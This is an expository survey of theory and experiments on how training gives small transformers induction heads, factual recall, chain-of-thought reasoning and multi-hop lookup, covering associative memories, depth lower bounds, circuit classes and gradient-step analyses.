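# How training teaches transformers to reason: theory and evidence on induction heads, factual recall, chain of thought and two-hop reasoning

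## The transformer, the four tasks and the kinds of evidence

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols, usually pieces of text, and predicts the next one. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as now the dominant architecture behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers choose the network's shape and training procedure, but they do not program particular skills into it. The skills come from the weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

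Since about 2023, theorists have tried to explain mathematically how training produces four basic skills: repeating a pattern from earlier in the prompt, answering from stored facts, solving a problem in written steps, and joining two premises into a conclusion. Much of this work uses very small networks and artificial data, because in these simple settings a person can still write down what every part of the network does.

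### Architecture and training

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a vector of d numbers that represents it. Since the order of tokens matters, the network adds a vector for the token's position to its embedding. If e(A) is the embedding of token A and p₃ is the vector for position 3, then the initial vector for an A in position 3 is e(A) + p₃.

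This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Layers exchange information only through it, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

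Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, which turns each embedding directly into a prediction. It can learn at most the statistics of bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring tokens. For instance, it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Learning anything beyond bigrams requires information from other positions, which attention heads supply.

An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream x at each position, using three weight matrices: a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value W_V x. To update position t, it compares the query there with the key at each position s, up to and including t itself. The comparison is a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The softmax function then turns these scores into weights that sum to one:

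aₜₛ = exp(qₜ·kₛ / √dₕ) / Σᵣ exp(qₜ·kᵣ / √dₕ)

Here dₕ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over all positions r up to t. Three equal scores give weights of one third each, while scores of 4, 0 and 0 give roughly 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. A moderate lead in score therefore concentrates nearly all the attention on one position. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O and adds it to the residual stream at position t. A layer usually runs several heads in parallel.

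The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) comes after attention and transforms the vector at each position without access to the others. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In Barez and colleagues' rough description, attention mainly moves and combines information across positions, while MLPs often retrieve facts.

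At the end, the network scores every token k in the vocabulary by comparing the final vector with the token's output embedding o(k). A softmax turns these scores into a predicted probability for each possible next token. Training measures the error by the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. For a weight matrix W and step size η, the update is W ← W − η∇L(W).

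Theorists often idealise this procedure. They may replace the loss on the finite training set with the population loss, the average error over all possible data, which removes sampling noise. They may also make the steps infinitely small, which turns gradient descent into a differential equation called gradient flow. Real training curves often show plateaus, where the loss hardly moves before it suddenly drops, and much of the theory is meant to explain them.

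In-weights learning stores information in the weights during training. The weights normally stay fixed afterward, but the model can still use new information in its prompt. This is in-context learning, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines as learning with frozen weights, where only the hidden states change as the model processes the prompt. The four tasks rely on these two kinds of learning in different proportions.

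### The four tasks

A model can do the copying task using only the prompt. Given A B C A, it should predict B, because B came after A last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which a model that copies will continue with "sat on the mat". The rule holds whatever A and B are, so it also covers pairs that never occurred together in the training data.

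In factual recall, the model must produce an answer that is stored in its weights and does not appear in the prompt. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, treat a fact as a rule that maps a subject and a relation to an answer. For example, "France" and "capital" give "Paris". In their artificial version of the task, the subject and the relation appear at random positions among meaningless noise tokens, so the model must pick out these two tokens before it can recall the answer.

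A standard example of a problem solved in written steps is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. For 1 0 1 1 the answer is odd. A model can try to answer immediately, or it can write a running tally after each bit (odd, odd, even, odd). Each word of the tally depends only on the previous word and one new bit, so each step is easy. Intermediate steps like these, which the model writes out and can reread before it answers, are called a chain of thought.

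Two-hop reasoning combines "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" into "A leads to C". Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, use the classical example that Socrates is human and all humans are mortal, so Socrates is mortal. They call A the source entity, B the bridge entity and C the end entity. The model has to find the bridge to connect the two premises, even though the conclusion doesn't mention it. Other chains in the prompt make the task harder. If A is the father of B and B is the father of C, but the prompt also states that D is the father of E and E is the father of F, a model that picks the end of a chain at random will name F as A's grandchild half the time. Guo and colleagues put both premises in the prompt. In another version of the task, the premises are facts stored in the weights, and the model has to recall one fact to look up the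 next.

When the premises are in the prompt, two-hop reasoning amounts to copying twice. The model looks up what followed A, then looks up what followed that result. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, therefore treat it as a case of k-hop induction, in which the model does k lookups in a row.

### An induction head, layer by layer

An induction head is a two-layer mechanism that performs the copying task. For the five-token prompt C A B D A, for example, the right prediction is B.

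In the first layer, a "previous-token head" makes each position attend to the one before it. The match depends only on position, so the query from p₃, for example, matches the key from p₂. The head copies the earlier token into the later position's residual stream, so the position of B now holds both B and a copy of A. The head's value and output matrices transform A's original embedding, so the copy is a different vector, written here as A′.

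| Position | Token | Copy added in layer one | Match with the last A in layer two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C′ (no earlier position exists) | weak |
| 2 | A | C′ | weak |
| 3 | B | A′ | strong |
| 4 | D | B′ | weak |
| 5 | A | D′ | weak |

In the second layer, the induction head makes its prediction from position 5. The query there comes from the token A, and the head's weights match A with A′. Only position 3 contains A′, so it gets a high attention score. If that score is 5 and the others are 0, position 3 receives about 97 percent of the attention. The head then maps the token at position 3, B, to B's output embedding. This gives B the highest output score, so the model predicts B.

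The head matches A with A′ because the vector A′ carries the information "the token before this one was A". Positions 2 and 5 both contain an ordinary A, so a head that matched A with A would attend to those positions and get no information about what comes next. The second head has nothing to match until an earlier layer has made the copies, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

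Tracing every matrix in this way is difficult in a large model, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour. They show the model a random sequence of tokens and then repeat it. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token ("prefix matching") and its output raises that token's score ("copying"). Because the tokens are random, the model cannot be relying on memorised common phrases.

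### Weight matrices as associative memories

Every step of this mechanism is a lookup: from a position to the previous position, from A to A′, and from the token B to its output embedding. One matrix can store a table of such lookups. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) base their analysis of training in *Birth of a Transformer* on this idea, and much of the later theory also uses it.

Suppose that multiplying a matrix W by the vector u₁ should give v₁, and multiplying it by u₂ should give v₂. An associative memory does this by adding up one outer product per pair. The outer product vuᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of u. For two pairs the memory is

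W = v₁u₁ᵀ + v₂u₂ᵀ

and in general W = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼuᵢᵀ, where αᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between input i and output j.

A small example shows that this works. Let u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and u₂ = (0.8, −0.6), and let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). The sum of the two outer products has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying it by u₁ gives (0.36 + 0.64, 0.48 − 0.48) = (1, 0), which is v₁. Multiplying it by u₂ gives (0, 1), which is v₂.

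The retrieval is exact because u₁ and u₂ are orthogonal (their dot product is zero). If u₂ were (1, 0) instead, its dot product with u₁ would be 0.6, and W u₁ would be v₁ + 0.6v₂ = (1, 0.6). *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls v₁ the signal and 0.6v₂ the noise. The model still retrieves v₁, because it takes the best match, and (1, 0.6) has a dot product of 1 with v₁ and only 0.6 with v₂. But more stored pairs add more noise, which limits how many a matrix can hold.

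A space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually orthogonal embedding vectors, and vocabularies often have more than d tokens. Theorists therefore often use random embeddings, whose overlaps are small but not zero. Bietti and colleagues put the typical overlap at about 1/√d, which is 0.09 for the 128 dimensions of their main experiments and 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions.

In these terms, the induction head consists of three memories. To keep the algebra simple, Bietti and colleagues merge the query and key matrices of each layer into one. The first layer's matrix is the sum of pₜpₜ₋₁ᵀ over all positions, the second layer's is the sum of e(A)A′ᵀ over all tokens A that the head should respond to, and the output matrix links each attended token to its output embedding. A matrix of the same form can also store bigram statistics. If the strength αᵢⱼ is the logarithm of the probability that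 token j follows token i, applying the softmax to the matrix's scores gives the bigram probabilities for all pairs of tokens.

Zhong and colleagues apply the idea to attention as a whole. In their account, the keys and values of the current prompt form a short-term memory that disappears when the model has finished, while the MLP's weights hold a long-term memory learned in training. A matrix acts on each embedding in a sum separately, so W(u₁ + u₂) is always Wu₁ + Wu₂. This limits its use for factual recall, because it cannot map the combination of "France" and "capital" to a vector unrelated to its outputs for the two words separately. Bietti and colleagues point out that such mappings need something nonlinear, such as an MLP.

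### Why gradient descent writes such memories

The memories so far were written by hand. Lemma 1 of Bietti and colleagues shows that gradient descent produces matrices of the same form. Their model has a single trainable matrix W between fixed embeddings. Given a token z, the model assigns each possible next token k the score o(k)ᵀW e(z).

The derivation takes three steps. For the cross-entropy loss, a small increase in the score of token k changes the loss at a rate equal to the predicted probability of k, minus 1 if k is the token that really came next. A small change in W, in turn, changes the score of k at a rate given by the outer product o(k)e(z)ᵀ, since each entry of W enters the score multiplied by one number from o(k) and one from e(z). The chain rule multiplies these two rates, and averaging over the data gives

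∇L(W) = Σ p(z) (p̂(k|z) − p(k|z)) o(k)e(z)ᵀ

where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens z and k, p̂(k|z) is the model's probability that k follows z, and p(k|z) is the true one. The gradient is thus a sum of outer products, each with a weight equal to the model's error on that pair times the frequency of z.

In a vocabulary of four tokens where B always follows A, a model that starts from W = 0 gives each candidate a probability of 0.25. One step of gradient descent strengthens the link from A to B by 0.75 and weakens the links from A to each of the other three tokens by 0.25, all multiplied by the step size and the frequency of A. Every later step adds more terms of the same kind. The trained matrix is therefore an associative memory of which token follows which, and it always equals some multiple of the starting matrix plus a weighted sum of outer products o(j)e(i)ᵀ.

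With only one matrix to train, the problem is also convex, so the loss has no local minimum worse than the best solution, and gradient descent with a suitable step size gets close to that solution. A full transformer has no such guarantee, because its matrices multiply one another and the gradient update to each depends on what the others already contain. When Bietti and colleagues trained an induction head, for example, the matrices that direct attention learned nothing until the second layer's output matrix had stored the right links. Lemma 1 shows what kind of matrix gradient descent builds, but we don't yet know whether the right pairs will end up in the right matrices in a network of several layers.

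### What a transformer can express and what it can learn

Because of this gap, we need to separate three questions. The first is whether any setting of the weights performs the task, in which case the task is expressible. The second is whether gradient descent, starting from random weights, reaches such a setting, in which case the task is learnable. The third is how many training examples and steps this takes. The number of examples is the task's sample complexity. The three memories above show that copying is expressible, but not whether it is learnable or how many examples and steps learning it would take.

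*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) calls parity a canonical example of the difference between what transformers can represent and what they learn. Earlier work has proved that transformers can represent parity, but experiments keep finding that they fail to learn it. The function is unusually sensitive because flipping any single bit of the input changes the answer. Altabaa and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to give the answer directly, without written steps. With strings of only eight bits and 65,536 training examples, its accuracy on the training data was between 49.7 and 59.1 percent in five runs, where guessing gives about 50. A shortage of data does not explain this failure, because the model could not fit even the examples it was trained on. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the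 obstacle lies in optimisation.

They found a similar gap for repeated lookups. Six of the seven theories they compared make a prediction about k-hop induction, and five of those predict that it is easy for a fixed number of hops. Their small transformers learned one hop, but within the same training budget they solved two hops only on the shortest inputs and never solved three. Across all their tasks, predictions that something is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy, largely because "easy" tends to mean that someone has constructed suitable weights by hand.

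Whether a transformer learns a task can also depend on the feedback it gets during training. In one of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks, small transformers had to decide whether a graph contained a particular edge, which only requires checking a list. They failed when training scored only the final answer, but transformers with the same architecture learned the task when training gave feedback on every edge. Written reasoning steps can also allow denser feedback, which is one reason learning theorists are interested in them.

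### The kinds of study

The evidence on these questions is of several kinds. Existence proofs construct specific weights to show that a valid solution exists, as the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) explains, while lower bounds prove that no network below a certain size or depth can do the task. Theorems about gradient descent analyze training itself, often with simplifications such as staged training, in which one matrix learns at a time while the others stay frozen. Nichani and colleagues combine constructions, lower bounds and an analysis of gradient flow in a single paper. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) divides the theory of written reasoning into work on expressivity and on training dynamics. Other researchers reduce training to a few equations. Guo and colleagues use a model with three parameters, and Gibson, Cui and Reddy, in *Distinct mechanisms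 underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), use symmetries to simplify the training dynamics. In controlled experiments, researchers train small transformers from scratch on artificial data that they can vary. Others observe language models trained on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues, for example, followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times to see what changed.

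## Proofs of what a transformer can compute and store

The existence proofs and lower bounds in this section concern the best possible weights and do not consider training. The network size a task requires usually depends on n, the prompt length.

### Why one layer cannot copy

The induction head described earlier uses two layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that one layer is not enough unless it is very large. A one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of dimension m and p bits per number can copy correctly only if hmp grows at least in proportion to the input length n. Two layers can do it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and about log n bits per number.

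The proof comes from communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute something together. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a number i between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name her i-th bit. Alice doesn't know i, so she has to send at least k bits. If she sent fewer, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would name the wrong bit for one of them at any position where they differ.

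Sanford and colleagues turn this game into a copying prompt. Alice's bits fill every second position. Bob puts a 0 in front of each bit, except that he puts a question mark in front of bit i. The prompt ends with another question mark. If Alice has 1 0 1 1 and Bob has i = 3, the prompt is

0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **1** ?

with Alice's bits in bold. The right continuation is the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is Alice's third bit.

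Suppose a one-layer transformer solves this task. At the last position, each head outputs a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights. In a single layer, the key and value at each position depend only on that position and its token, and both players know the query, which comes from the final question mark. Alice can therefore compute her share of both sums and send it to Bob, who adds his own share and computes the answer. Her message contains m + 1 numbers per head, or roughly hmp bits in total. The message must be at least k bits long, so hmp must be at least proportional to k, which is about half of n.

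This argument fails for a transformer with two layers. After the first layer, the position of each of Alice's bits also holds a copy of the token before it, which belongs to Bob, so Alice can no longer compute her keys without knowing i.

The proof needs no unproved assumption. It allows any query, key, value and output functions, so the limit still applies if the layer has an MLP. But for a layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, hmp is about 147,000, and the theorem rules out such a layer only for prompts of several hundred thousand tokens. It therefore does not explain why Bietti and colleagues found one-layer models hard to train on much shorter sequences.

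*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs are enough for the basic induction head. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are also enough for heads that match any number of recent tokens instead of only the last one. An earlier construction with one head per layer used three. The one-layer limit also applies to tasks other than copying. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built weights, a small single layer cannot check whether brackets balance.

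### How many associations fit into a matrix

An associative memory becomes noisier as it stores more pairs. Nichani and colleagues calculate how many it can hold when every token has a random embedding of length 1 and every input has its own output. A d-by-d matrix can then store N pairs as long as d² exceeds N times some power of log N. With orthogonal embeddings, it can store only d pairs.

For d = 768, the orthogonal limit is 768 pairs. If the vectors may overlap slightly, the space has room for far more of them, and the question becomes how much noise the overlaps cause. Let y be the correct output for input x. With W as the sum of the outer products of all stored pairs, the score of y is

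o(y)ᵀW e(x) = 1 + Σ (o(y)·o(y′)) (e(x)·e(x′))

where the sum runs over all other stored pairs (x′, y′). Each overlap is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, in either direction. Every noise term multiplies two overlaps, so it is only about 0.0013. The terms also have random signs and largely cancel, so N of them add up to about √N/d. With 10,000 stored pairs, the noise is around 0.13. The correct output scores close to 1 and the wrong ones close to 0, so nearly every lookup succeeds, with 13 times as many pairs as orthogonal embeddings allow.

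The noise reaches the size of the signal when N approaches d², which is 589,824 for a matrix with d = 768. The practical limit is lower because a lookup fails if even one of thousands of wrong answers happens to score above the right one. Nichani and colleagues found that matrices they trained could store N pairs when d² was proportional to N log N, and the logarithm comes from these chance failures. If d² equaled N log N exactly (with the natural logarithm), the same matrix would store about 54,000 pairs.

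When many inputs share an output instead of each having its own, the overlap between outputs in those noise terms is 1 rather than 0.036, and the capacity can fall to about d.

An MLP with m hidden units can store a number of associations proportional to md, again up to logarithmic factors. In the construction, the nonlinear function effectively raises the overlap between two inputs to a power. Squaring, for example, leaves an exact match at 1 but shrinks an overlap of 0.036 to 0.0013. With the common width m = 4d and d = 768, md is about 2.4 million.

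### How many facts fit into one layer

Nichani and colleagues then apply these memories to their factual recall task, in which a subject and a relation appear among noise tokens. With S subjects and R relations, there are SR facts. They build two one-layer transformers that answer every question correctly. In both, the attention heads pick out the subject and the relation from the noise.

The first transformer has no MLP. Its value and output matrices map "France" to the sum of all answers about France, and "capital" to the sum of all capitals. "Paris" is the only token in both sums, so it gets the highest score. The model only needs to give the right answer the highest score, which a linear map can do even though it cannot send the pair "France" and "capital" to an arbitrary vector. In the second transformer, attention adds the embeddings of "France" and "capital", and the MLP maps this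 sum to "Paris".

A model can store all the facts if it has about as many attention parameters as facts, or about as many MLP parameters. Its heads must also together be large enough to recognise all S + R subjects and relations. Without an MLP, the model also needs an embedding dimension of at least about the number of relations and the number of possible answers per relation. The proof assumes that no answer belongs to two relations.

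No other design could do much better, because a random table with N entries and M possible outputs contains N log₂ M bits of information, and a model with fewer bits cannot reproduce it. With 65,536 possible outputs, each entry takes 16 bits, so a 768-by-768 matrix of 16-bit numbers can hold at most 589,824 entries. The estimate of 54,000 is about one-eleventh of that, and results stated "up to logarithms" ignore gaps of this kind. For facts, the same counting shows that a model needs at least SR log₂ D bits, where D is the number of possible answers per relation, plus the bits needed to record which answers belong to which relation. The count leaves out the embeddings, which Nichani and colleagues treat as fixed and shared with the rest of the network.

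The bound also limits how fast the loss can fall as models grow. If the frequency of the x-th most common association is proportional to 1/x², the lowest possible loss is inversely proportional to the number of bits, so doubling the model's size can at best halve the loss. A model gets close to this minimum by storing the most frequent associations first.

### How many hops fit into L layers

In the k-hop task, the model repeats the induction lookup k times. In the prompt b a e b c a b e b d e a, the last token is a. The previous a is followed by b, so one hop gives b. The nearest b before that one is followed by c, so two hops give c.

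An induction head makes one hop in two layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) shows that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, with one head per layer and a fixed embedding dimension, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Adding a layer for each further hop, the obvious extension, would take k + 1 layers. For sixteen hops, that is 17 layers instead of 6.

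The saving comes from processing all positions in parallel. After the second layer, every position holds the result of its own one-hop lookup. In the third layer, each position attends to the place its lookup led to and copies the result stored there, giving it a two-hop result. This is double induction, an induction lookup applied to the results of other induction lookups. The fourth layer combines two-hop results into four-hop results, and so on.

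For two hops, however, both methods take three layers, so we cannot use the theorem to predict which one a trained three-layer model will use. In the experiments on two-hop prompts described later, trained models make one hop per layer.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, ask how many reasoning steps a transformer can carry out in a fixed number of layers. They assume that a position can collect information from its neighbour in the same premise or from an earlier position that shares a token with it, and that the vectors are large enough to keep everything. Under these assumptions, the number of steps depends on the order of the premises.

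| Layers L | One hop per layer | Parallel lookups, any order: 2^(L−1) − 1 | Parallel lookups, best order: (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | 40 |

A three-layer model shows why the order of the premises matters. Suppose the premises are 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 4→5, and the question starts from 1. The first layer joins the two tokens of each premise. In the second layer, the position of 3→4 can combine its premise with 2→3 and 4→5 to hold the whole chain from 2 to 5, but only if both come before it, since a position cannot attend to later ones. By then the last position has retrieved 2, so in the third layer it can attend to the chain and reach 5. If the premises come in their natural order, the position of 3→4 cannot attend to 4→5, and the last position gets only as far as 4.

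Tian and colleagues trained three-layer transformers to test this. The models solved three-step problems perfectly. On four-step problems, accuracy was about 90 percent when the third premise came after the second and fourth, and about 20 percent otherwise. But the upper limit applies only to networks that move information according to these rules, not to transformers in general.

### Lower bounds on depth

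Sanford and colleagues argue that no transformer can solve k hops in far fewer than log k layers if its width is small compared with k and k grows with the prompt. Their argument uses massively parallel computation, a model in which many machines with limited memory exchange messages in rounds. They prove that these machines can simulate each transformer layer in a fixed number of rounds, so a very shallow transformer for k hops would give a very fast parallel algorithm. Such an algorithm would contradict the "one-versus-two-cycle" conjecture, which states that the machines need a number of rounds at least proportional to log N to distinguish one cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes.

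Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a depth bound without relying on any conjecture, for a harder task. The model has to apply L functions in turn, and most of the lookups also need a value that appears only at the end of the prompt. Earlier positions cannot attend to this value, so they cannot combine lookups in advance, and the doubling trick fails. They show that a model with L layers can do the task only if its size grows as a power of n, while a small model with L + 1 layers can do it. Earlier unconditional bounds of this kind, such as the one on computing f(g(x)) in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), applied only to a single layer.

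The new bound rules out very little in practice. For two layers, it requires the product of the number of heads, head dimension and bits to exceed n^(1/256), which is only about 1.06 when n is a million. The bound matters because it proves that extra depth can help in principle.

### What written steps add

A transformer of fixed depth can perform only a fixed number of sequential operations, however long the prompt is. Theorists describe this limit with circuits of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a polynomial number of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that transformers stay within TC⁰ if they answer immediately and use about log n bits per number for a prompt of length n. If the number of bits is fixed, they stay within AC⁰, whose circuits have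 no majority gates. Parity is in TC⁰ but has been proven to lie outside AC⁰, so a transformer that answers immediately can represent parity for strings of every length only if its precision grows with the length.

Written steps remove the limit on depth, because every token the model writes enters the network again at the first layer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, construct a transformer that evaluates a circuit by writing the value of one gate at a time. The vector for each position stores the type of the next gate and where to find its two inputs. Attention fetches the inputs, the MLP applies the gate, and the model writes the result. With T written tokens, it can evaluate any circuit of T gates. The running tally for parity works in the same way. Li and colleagues note that this also explains why writing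 a row of dots was no better than answering directly in an earlier experiment, because the dots carry no intermediate results.

How much the model gains depends on how much it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares transformers with Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape one step at a time. The paper's transformer, with slightly modified attention and normalisation, writes one token per machine step. It finds the symbol at the machine's current place on the tape by attending to the last step at which the machine was there.

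A chain whose length grows only as log n adds little. Li and colleagues explain that the number of possible chains is then polynomial in n, so a circuit can check all of them in parallel. A number of steps proportional to n lets a transformer simulate any finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states and no tape. Polynomially many steps let it solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

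Tracking shuffled objects illustrates the difference. The model reads a list of n rearrangements of five objects and must work out their combined effect. Written steps let the model record the order after each rearrangement. A fixed-depth transformer cannot solve the problem for all n without them, assuming that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, the class of circuits with two-input gates and depth proportional to log n. When Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task, the models learned it well with written steps, but accuracy without them mostly stayed near 20 percent, the rate for guessing among five options.

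Two of the results on written steps do not depend on unproven conjectures. Chen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can solve their composition task by writing L steps, while a small L-layer transformer cannot solve it without written steps. Sanford and colleagues prove that a small one-layer model needs to write at least k tokens to make k hops. A network with about log k layers can make the same hops without writing anything, so a chain of thought can be a slow substitute for depth when a problem allows parallel work.

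### The conjectures behind the conditional bounds

Several of the impossibility results depend on unproven assumptions about complexity classes. The class L contains the problems that a machine can solve using memory proportional to log n, and NL contains those it can solve with the same amount of memory if it is also allowed to guess.

| Conditional result | Conjecture it needs |
|---|---|
| k hops take about log k layers | One-versus-two-cycle conjecture |
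| Tracking five shuffled objects takes written steps | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Deciding whether a directed path connects two nodes takes written steps | NL is not contained in TC⁰ |
| Solving linear equations takes written steps | P is not contained in TC⁰ |
| About log n written steps are too few for the last two problems | NL and P are not contained in L |

Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026 that it was still unknown even whether TC⁰ equals P. If they are equal, all four conjectures about circuit and memory classes are false, but most researchers believe they differ. The cycle conjecture also appears to be open, since a November 2026 revision of Tian and colleagues' paper still describes the log k bound as conditional on it.

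The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a proof checked in the Lean proof language, as 许 (2026) reported in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Any bound on transformers that assumes the hypothesis is therefore no longer supported. None of the results above assume it, and its failure does not settle whether fixed-depth circuits can solve every problem in P.

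### Why existence does not guarantee learning

Training may be unable to find a transformer that can be constructed by hand. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) use the same doubling idea to construct a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers for a task related to k-hop. They also prove that a broad class of learners, used to model gradient descent, needs computing time or data exponential in k if all the training examples have the full k hops. The matrix that stores about d² associations is much easier to learn, because a single gradient step on a simple loss produces it. Learning to pick the subject and relation out of a prompt takes longer.

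Most of the lower bounds above concern models that must be right on every input as prompts grow without limit, so a smaller model may still answer most ordinary prompts correctly. But where a lower bound applies, it holds for every training method, whatever the data, optimiser or reward, because the weights needed to solve the task do not exist.

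## Proofs that gradient descent builds an induction head

The networks in the previous section have hand-chosen weights. For the induction head, theorists have also proved that gradient descent finds such weights, in models whose updates are simple enough to calculate by hand. Bietti and colleagues began this line of work in 2023 with a small experiment and a calculation that explains the order in which the parts of the head form.

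### Bigrams that change from one sequence to the next

Their data are sequences of 256 characters from an alphabet of 65. Most characters follow the bigram statistics of a sample of Shakespeare's text, which are the same in every sequence. A few characters are triggers. Within one sequence a trigger always has the same successor, but the successor changes from sequence to sequence. For example, a might always be followed by b in one sequence and by k in the next. A model can store the ordinary bigrams in its weights, but it has to find a trigger's successor in the prompt.

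Bietti and colleagues first trained ordinary transformers with one attention head and one MLP per layer. They measured how accurately each model predicted the character after a trigger, from the trigger's second occurrence onward. A two-layer model reached over 99 percent when the triggers were the same characters throughout training, and 95 percent when each sequence had its own random triggers. A one-layer model reached about 55 percent. The induction head responded only to the trigger characters when they were fixed but to every repeated character when they were random, so with random triggers the model also had to balance the copied character against the usual bigram prediction.

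The analysis uses a simplified two-layer model, which keeps the embeddings at their random starting values and freezes most of the matrices that transform a token when a head copies it. A random matrix turns an embedding into a vector that barely overlaps with the original, so the frozen matrices already turn A into a distinct copy, A′. Training only has to learn the three memories of the induction head and a linear layer that stores the ordinary bigrams.

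The finding that the attention matrices learn nothing before the second layer's output matrix does comes from a test in which the bigram layer was removed and some matrices were held fixed for the first 300 training steps. The output matrix could learn the right links by itself. Of the two attention matrices, the second layer's was easier to learn first.

### Three gradient steps

An informal theorem in the same paper explains this order. It assumes one trigger per sequence, equally frequent tokens, and prompts that end on the trigger's second occurrence. The three matrices start at zero, so each head attends equally to every position it can see. One gradient step on each matrix, from the last to the first, then builds the induction head. Suppose the trigger is A and its successor is B.

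Gradient descent first trains the second layer's output matrix. With uniform attention, the head passes on the average of all tokens in the prompt, and most of this average is noise. But when the correct answer is B, B must have appeared after the first A, so these prompts contain on average about one more B than they would by chance. Averaging the gradient over prompts removes the noise and keeps this surplus, so the step links B to B's output embedding. The same happens for every other token. Predictions stay close to chance because the head cannot yet pick out the token that followed A.

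Gradient descent next trains the second layer's attention matrix. The output matrix now raises the score for B when the layer attends to B, so more attention to B's position lowers the loss. The gradient step therefore links the query A to whatever distinguishes the key at B's position from the average key. The first layer still attends uniformly, so each position holds an equal mix of copies of all the tokens so far. In a prompt of 100 tokens with A at position 49 and B at position 50, the mix at position 50 contains A′ with a weight of 1/50, or 0.02. The average weight of A′ over all positions is only about 0.007, because the positions before the first A contain none of it and the later ones dilute it. The step therefore links the query A to A′.

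Gradient descent learns the first layer's attention matrix last. At this point the second layer attends to every position from the first A onward, because each of them contains some A′. The loss would fall if A′ were concentrated at B's position, so when B is at position 50, position 50 should attend to position 49. B's position varies across prompts, so the gradient averaged over many prompts links each position to the one before it, while other links become negligible, and the first layer becomes a previous-token head.

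The steps have to come in this order because the gradient for each matrix contains the later matrices as factors. The update to the second layer's attention is proportional to the score that the attended tokens give to the right answer, and this score is zero while the output matrix is zero. The update to the first layer's attention depends on both later matrices, so at the start only the output matrix has a nonzero gradient.

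The same account suggests why the induction head forms more slowly on some data. When Bietti and colleagues trained all the matrices of the simplified model together, it learned the ordinary bigrams first and the induction head later. The head took longer to form if there were few triggers, if the triggers were rare characters, or if they varied between sequences. Few or rare triggers give the output matrix fewer successors to learn from, and varying triggers require the second layer's attention to store more pairs of A and A′. Diverse data also made the mechanism more general. Models trained on uniformly random successors could copy any successor, while models trained on successors typical of Shakespeare were worse at copying unusual ones.

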